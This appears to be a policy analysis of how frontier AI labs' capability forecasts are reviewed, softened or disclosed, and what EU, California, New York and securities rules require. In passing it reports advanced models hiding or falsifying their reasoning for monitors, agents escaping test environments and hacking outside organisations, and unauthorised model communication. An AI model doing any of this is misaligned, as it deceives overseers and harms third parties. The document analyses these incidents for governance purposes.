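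Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said that two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It did face a deadline, since about six months had passed since the first report, the longest gap its policy allows. Even so, if Anthropic agreed that a section was too reassuring, it should have changed the section, because a reader who skips the review at the end will get the more reassuring version.

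#### How much such a review is worth

Claude's criticisms are more credible than its praise. Anthropic's staff could check each criticism against the company's records, and the company had no obvious reason to concede points that made it look worse. A model also has no career to protect, and it can search far more messages than a human reviewer could read in a day.

The praise is harder to trust because Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose what it could see and wrote its instructions. Mythos 5 may also have the same blind spots as the other Claude models in the report. If it were misaligned in a way that Anthropic had missed, the report would be seriously wrong and Mythos 5 might not disclose it. The review took 24 minutes, which may be plenty of time for a model to read 186 pages, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the internal record it searched.

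Anthropic could measure some of this by planting known omissions in practice drafts. Suppose there is an even chance that a draft contains a serious omission, and that the reviewer finds 60% of such omissions and raises no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance that there is still an omission is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

If the reviewer finds only 20% of omissions, the chance of an omission is still 44% after a clean review. Without a measured detection rate, readers can learn about particular faults from the review, but little about whether others remain.

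### What David Robinson alleges

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, and was the lead writer of Astra's system card, according to thezvi. In October 2026 he announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned because the company's culture was broken.

His main complaint is that OpenAI releases systems and then strengthens safeguards when problems appear, which it calls iterative deployment. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that this approach starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wants the kind of redundancy found in nuclear power stations and airports, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he met at OpenAI had worked on aircraft or reactor safety.

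Optimism like that could lead staff to soften a forecast, or executives to ignore one. But press accounts of the essay and of Robinson's interviews contain no allegation that anyone at OpenAI altered, softened or withheld a forecast. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports that he instead told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that OpenAI kept publishing warnings while it continued to train and deploy the models it was warning about. If he is right, the warnings were communicated but did not change OpenAI's decisions enough.

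According to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, Robinson also cited a warning by Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, that a rapid acceleration in capabilities could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future. So at least one director already took this possibility seriously. Robinson himself thought loss of control was "still a little ways out", according to WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

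OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Astra's slower release supports the second claim. Joshua Achiam, a former colleague, agreed with the core of Robinson's critique and wrote that practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

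### The staff warnings in Axios

The next month, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic described similar fears. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders did not grasp how severe the risks were.

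These sources did not allege that anyone had changed a forecast either. "Out of touch" could mean that the executives never received the warnings or that they heard them and gave them too little weight. Public statements make the second reading more likely. Altman endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive had published his own call to slow down.

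Recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies, so their expectations had probably been too low. Sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for monitors. If so, evaluators may pass on a flawed estimate, which could reach executives and boards even if everyone in between reports it accurately.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply included an estimate of when the models might become too dangerous to use even internally.

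### Stress-testing teams and dissent channels

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team challenges the company's safety arguments. For the 2025 pilot, the team and other technical employees could read all the redacted text, and Anthropic asked the team whether the redactions were appropriate. Wide internal access is a useful check because a manager can't easily misstate a result that hundreds of colleagues can look up. But internal review does not always fix a weak argument before publication. METR found that the February 2026 section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, even though Anthropic had reviewed it internally.

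Formal dissent channels work best when someone has broken a rule. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, any employee can report a possible violation of the policy or a concern about how the company carries it out. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report non-compliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about that officer. But an evaluator whose 40% forecast becomes "unlikely" in a summary may have nothing to report, because no rule required the forecast.

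Going beyond these channels can be risky. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in 2026 for what Mint describes as policy violations involving sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more cautious. Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. In July, hundreds of OpenAI employees, who had evidently not got everything they wanted from inside the company, signed an open letter asking the government for rules to slow AI development.

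A better channel would let evaluators attach their own probabilities, and any minority view, to the copy that directors receive, without anyone having to make a complaint. Executives could still disagree, but they would have to do so in front of the board.

### The Trust's unused power

Since April 29, 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). The Trust did not use this power for the August report.

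The Trust may have had good reasons not to request another review, since a second reviewer might have repeated much of METR's work on the report. But Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews, whereas a review requested by the Trust would at least be started by people who do not manage the company and have no money in it. The Trust's power to request a review is also most useful in cases like August, when Anthropic's policy did not require an outside review because the company had concluded that none of its models crossed a threshold.

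The Trust could start by asking that a reviewer compare the evaluators' original estimates with the papers that directors received, and publish only whether the papers still included the probabilities, conditions and disagreements.

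## What the law requires and whom it protects

Anthropic gave the Trust its power to request a review and could remove that power by rewriting its policy. Companies can't drop legal duties so easily. The European Union, California and New York have passed rules for developers of the most advanced models, and Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has added duties under securities law. Only the EU's rules call for an estimate of when a company will have a more dangerous model, and the company can leave that estimate out of what it publishes.

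| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | US securities law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company forecast? | Yes, if it has signed the Code | Only if its own framework requires it | Only if its own framework requires it | Only known trends that could matter to investors |
| Who gets the information? | The EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries | The public; a state office for risks from internal use | The public; a state office for risks from internal use | Investors |
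| What may it withhold? | Almost nothing from the AI Office | Trade secrets and sensitive security details, with a notice | The same | Facts that are not material |
| What if it misleads? | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Damages to investors |
| Who may speak out? | Workers who report breaches | Safety staff, to authorities and superiors | No rule of its own | Anyone, to the securities regulator |

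### The EU's timeline estimates

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes such risk in any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for the companies that provide these models. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. None of the four duties explicitly requires forecasting.

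That duty comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and the Commission published in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The duty is in Measure 1.1 of the safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. For each systemic risk that they divide into tiers, signatories must provide "estimates of timelines" for when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. An estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The company must justify each estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

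A tier is roughly what this reference calls a capability threshold. Suppose a company has defined three tiers of cyberattack capability and its best model is in the first. The company must estimate when it will have a model in the second tier and, once it has one, when it will have a model in the third. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so there is always another tier to forecast. The wording covers any model the company will "have", including those it doesn't plan to release.

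This is stricter than the informal forecasts that Anthropic dropped from its policy in February. But a company could still write "between three months and five years", and the Code sets no penalty for a wrong forecast. Under one of the Code's opening principles, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, will treat information about future developments as subject to change. This leniency is sensible because a company that risked a fine for every wrong date would give only the widest ranges.

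If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, the Code also requires it to take measures to keep them acceptable before proceeding.

Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model. It must describe how more advanced models may differ in capability, what techniques the company plans to use over the next six months, and the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. This last item is much like the table that Anthropic dropped from its public assessments in April. A company must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

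### Who signed, and who can read the estimates

The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act and must show its compliance in some other way.

xAI's own policy of that month contained no capability forecast, although the chapter it had signed calls for one. It may have given the AI Office an estimate separately. The public can't tell, because signatories write for two audiences. The AI Office gets the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. It also gets each model report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the company first sends an interim report. Companies may redact the model reports only where national security law requires it. The public gets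 summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries, and no rule obliges them to include the timeline estimates.

A company that wants to publish its estimates could use the format in METR's (2025) sample framework for signatories, which has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

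Confidential filing largely answers the objection that forecasts help rivals. It also lets the AI Office compare the estimates of several competitors, which no other reader can do. If four companies expect to reach a tier within a year and a fifth expects to take five years, the AI Office can ask the fifth why. But outsiders can't compare the estimates with what happened, so the value of the rule depends on how critically the AI Office reads them. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned in a statement published with the Code that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended creating a foresight unit and expanding the AI Safety unit to 100 staff.

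### The Commission's first steps

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to a formal request.

By early December the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that in October it asked Anthropic and OpenAI about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. It planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. Stanciuc's (2026) *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* reports that it was still assessing the companies' replies on December 6.

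The questions that Bloomberg describes concern the hacks and whether they affected organisations in the EU, not the companies' timeline estimates, but the outcome could still matter a lot for forecasts. The AI Act has exemptions for research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission adopts that view, it can also ask what a company expected of a model before release. The Commission may have to wait until a model goes on sale to act on a false estimate if the research exemption applies.

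Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of the Act. A softened forecast may not be a breach, so an evaluator who reported one might not be protected. The Code's wording is broader. It lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, that a company does not retaliate against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe is true. A forecast would qualify, but this is only an example of good practice, so it protects the evaluator much less than the directive does.

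### California makes companies keep their promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenues above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and comply with a safety framework that covers their capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally.

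The law does not require a forecast. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, and developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But a company that promises forecasts in its framework has to make them, or the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, which is useful, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can drop the promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

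SB 53 requires a company to follow whatever it publishes as its framework under the law, so a promise to forecast that appears only in another document may not be enforceable. OpenAI, for example, has both a *Preparedness Framework* and a *Frontier Governance Framework*.

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. A system card can serve as this report. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators. Google's three-week delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro card would now be illegal for a model above the limit.

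The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This requirement is the part of the law most likely to reveal upcoming capabilities, because companies use their next products internally first. The public can't read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The duty applies only to assessments the company has made, and a summary can easily leave out a date.

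Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A redacted forecast would therefore still exist if investigators sought it during that time.

SB 53 also bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception protects honest forecasters who turn out to be wrong, but it could also protect a company that chose the most convenient of several defensible readings of the evidence.

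#### Two gaps in the definitions

Under SB 53, a model counts as a frontier model only if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer. If his figures include all the training that the law counts, Anthropic had no duty to publish transparency reports on most of its recent models, and the law's ban on misleading statements about risk did not cover them either. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a law written for the most capable models should not depend on a threshold that many of them no longer meet. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the state's definition.

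SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful supervision, or evading control. The definition does not include faster AI research, so the ban does not cover a statement that AI will soon automate research unless it also bears on one of those outcomes. The EU Code is broader here because its definition of loss of control includes risks from models that improve themselves or build other models.

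#### Employees and penalties

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

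Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. This partly makes up for evaluators' lack of a direct route to the board. But the rules don't protect disclosures to journalists, so they would not have protected the employees who told Axios about their fears. Staff not covered by these rules have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

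The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate for a full year, an EU fine of 3% of revenue would be about $2 billion.

### New York's version and the federal challenge

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the text, which copies most of SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, the rules on redactions and the ban on misleading statements. Like SB 53, the act does not require developers to make forecasts.

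A few differences could make New York's law stronger than California's. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, while California requires only a description of its approach. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to report on internal use less often than every three months. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the department's power to write rules as broad. This power is the most promising difference for forecasts, because the department may be able to ask for more detail about future models without a new law.

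Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers cut the act's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for them. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees have to rely on New York's general labour law, which protects people who report illegal activity or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

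The main federal measure is an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the administration's push for federal legislation to replace state rules. If Congress passed such a law without reporting duties of its own, that law could override SB 53, including the ban on misleading statements about risk.

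### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the US public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing has 335 pages in all. One listed risk is that new models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. Another is that models that help build their successors could pass on hard-to-detect flaws. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify capabilities it should restrict.

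These verbal warnings are much like those in system cards, but the business plan reveals more about what Anthropic expects. thezvi reads the core of the plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If Anthropic is staking its future on this capability, it must think it has a fair chance of getting it. He also thinks the filing plays down the danger, writing that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment problems mostly as ordinary engineering.

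The listing did make one capability projection public, the one behind Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its AI research threshold. The next scheduled risk report might not have appeared until February. METR's study also came out in November, so the duty to inform investors may not have been the only reason for the announcement's timing.

#### Forecasts in a prospectus

Since 1995, a "safe harbor" in US securities law has protected companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements that turn out to be wrong, if the company included meaningful warnings or the investor can't prove the company knew the statement was false. But Congress excluded initial public offerings, because new investors know so little about the company. Anthropic therefore can't use the safe harbor for its first prospectus, although courts may still dismiss a claim about a forecast that came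 with specific warnings.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, a company is liable for a material false statement in its registration statement, even if the mistake was honest. It is also liable for omitting a fact that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. A capability forecast is an opinion, and in *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would want. For example, a company that writes "we believe our models are far from this threshold" could be liable if it does not disclose that most of its own evaluators disagree.

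Another rule comes close to requiring forecasts. A company must describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to materially affect its revenue or income. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh its probability against the size of its effect.

These disclosure rules protect investors, and they protect the public only incidentally. Crossing a capability threshold is probably material if it would delay a profitable product, but may not be if it raises the risk of an attack without affecting sales. Under the whistleblower rules, however, anyone can report a possible violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop them.

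### Questions from Congress

Some members of Congress have also asked what Anthropic knew, though mainly about incidents rather than forecasts. In August 2026, a group led by Representative Greg Casar sent the company questions about the hacks by its models. In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) called its reply insufficient. The questions he considered not fully answered included whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of such an incident, and what rules determine when staff must escalate incidents to leadership.

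Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its contractor Irregular had seen warning signs before July 23, which is the closest he comes in the letter to asking for a forecast. He cites a similar case at OpenAI, which acknowledged in its own report that an internal team had noticed its models' unauthorised communication in late May but that nobody had escalated its significance.

Casar set a deadline of September 15, but a letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, and lying to a committee during an investigation is a crime. Until a committee takes up the question, a company can decline to say what its staff expected.

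### The case of the deleted sentence

A hypothetical case shows how these rules would work together. A large developer is about to release a model. Its evaluators have written in the draft system card: "We expect our next model to cross our threshold for help with biological weapons in about four months." A manager cuts the sentence and publishes the rest without marking the redaction. The company has signed the EU Code, operates in California and New York, and has filed to sell shares. Both the current model and the next one are above the limit of 10^26 operations.

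**European Union.** Cutting the sentence from the public card is probably not a breach, because the public is entitled only to a summary. Compliance depends on the estimate that the AI Office has. If the company's framework still gives a range of 18 to 36 months, leaving it unchanged would break the company's commitment under the Code. It is uncertain whether that would also break the AI Act, because the Code is only one way to comply and the company could argue that it had assessed and reduced the risk by other means. That argument would fail if the Commission formally asked for the latest forecast and the company sent the old one, and the Commission could fine the company for the misleading answer alone.

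In California, the deletion alone is probably legal. The card must summarise assessments of the model being released, and the deleted sentence is about the next model. The duty to describe redactions probably doesn't apply either. SB 53 doesn't define a redaction, but if the term covered every sentence an editor cut from a draft, no company could comply.

Whether the company misled anyone depends more on the rest of the card. If the card makes no claim about future models, it has no statement about them that could mislead. But if it includes the claim that "our models show no sign of approaching this threshold", the attorney general could use the deleted sentence as evidence that the company's own evaluators disagreed. The company would reply that it acted in good faith because the forecast was weak. That defence would be much harder if the manager had written an email worrying about sales.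 If the company's framework promised to publish such forecasts, the deletion would clearly breach it.

A deletion in December 2026 does not breach New York's RAISE Act. From January 2027, New York will treat deletions the same way California does, unless New York writes rules that require more.

**Securities law.** Leaving the sentence out of the system card is not enough for a claim, because the Supreme Court decided in *Macquarie* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the main anti-fraud rule. The prospectus is riskier for the company. If the evaluators put the chance of a crossing at 60%, and a crossing would delay the next model and lose the company $5 billion in sales, the expected loss is $3 billion (0.6 × 5), which is material for almost any company. If the prospectus only warns that models "could" reach dangerous levels, investors could argue that the company is hiding what it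 expects. A court might not agree, because the best-known rulings on such warnings, including one about Facebook in 2023, concern risks that had already materialised, and the possible crossing here is still four months away.

**Congress.** The company has no duty to volunteer the sentence. It would have to produce the draft if a committee subpoenaed it.

The authorities would probably learn about the deletion only from an employee. The evaluator who wrote the sentence is almost certainly a covered employee in California. If the published card claims that the threshold is far away, the evaluator could reasonably believe that it is misleading and take the draft to the attorney general. SB 53 would protect the evaluator even if a court later found the card lawful. If the card makes no such claim, the evaluator would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific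 and substantial danger, which is much harder to show when the model doesn't exist yet. In either case, SB 53's whistleblower rules would not protect the evaluator for giving the sentence to a newspaper.
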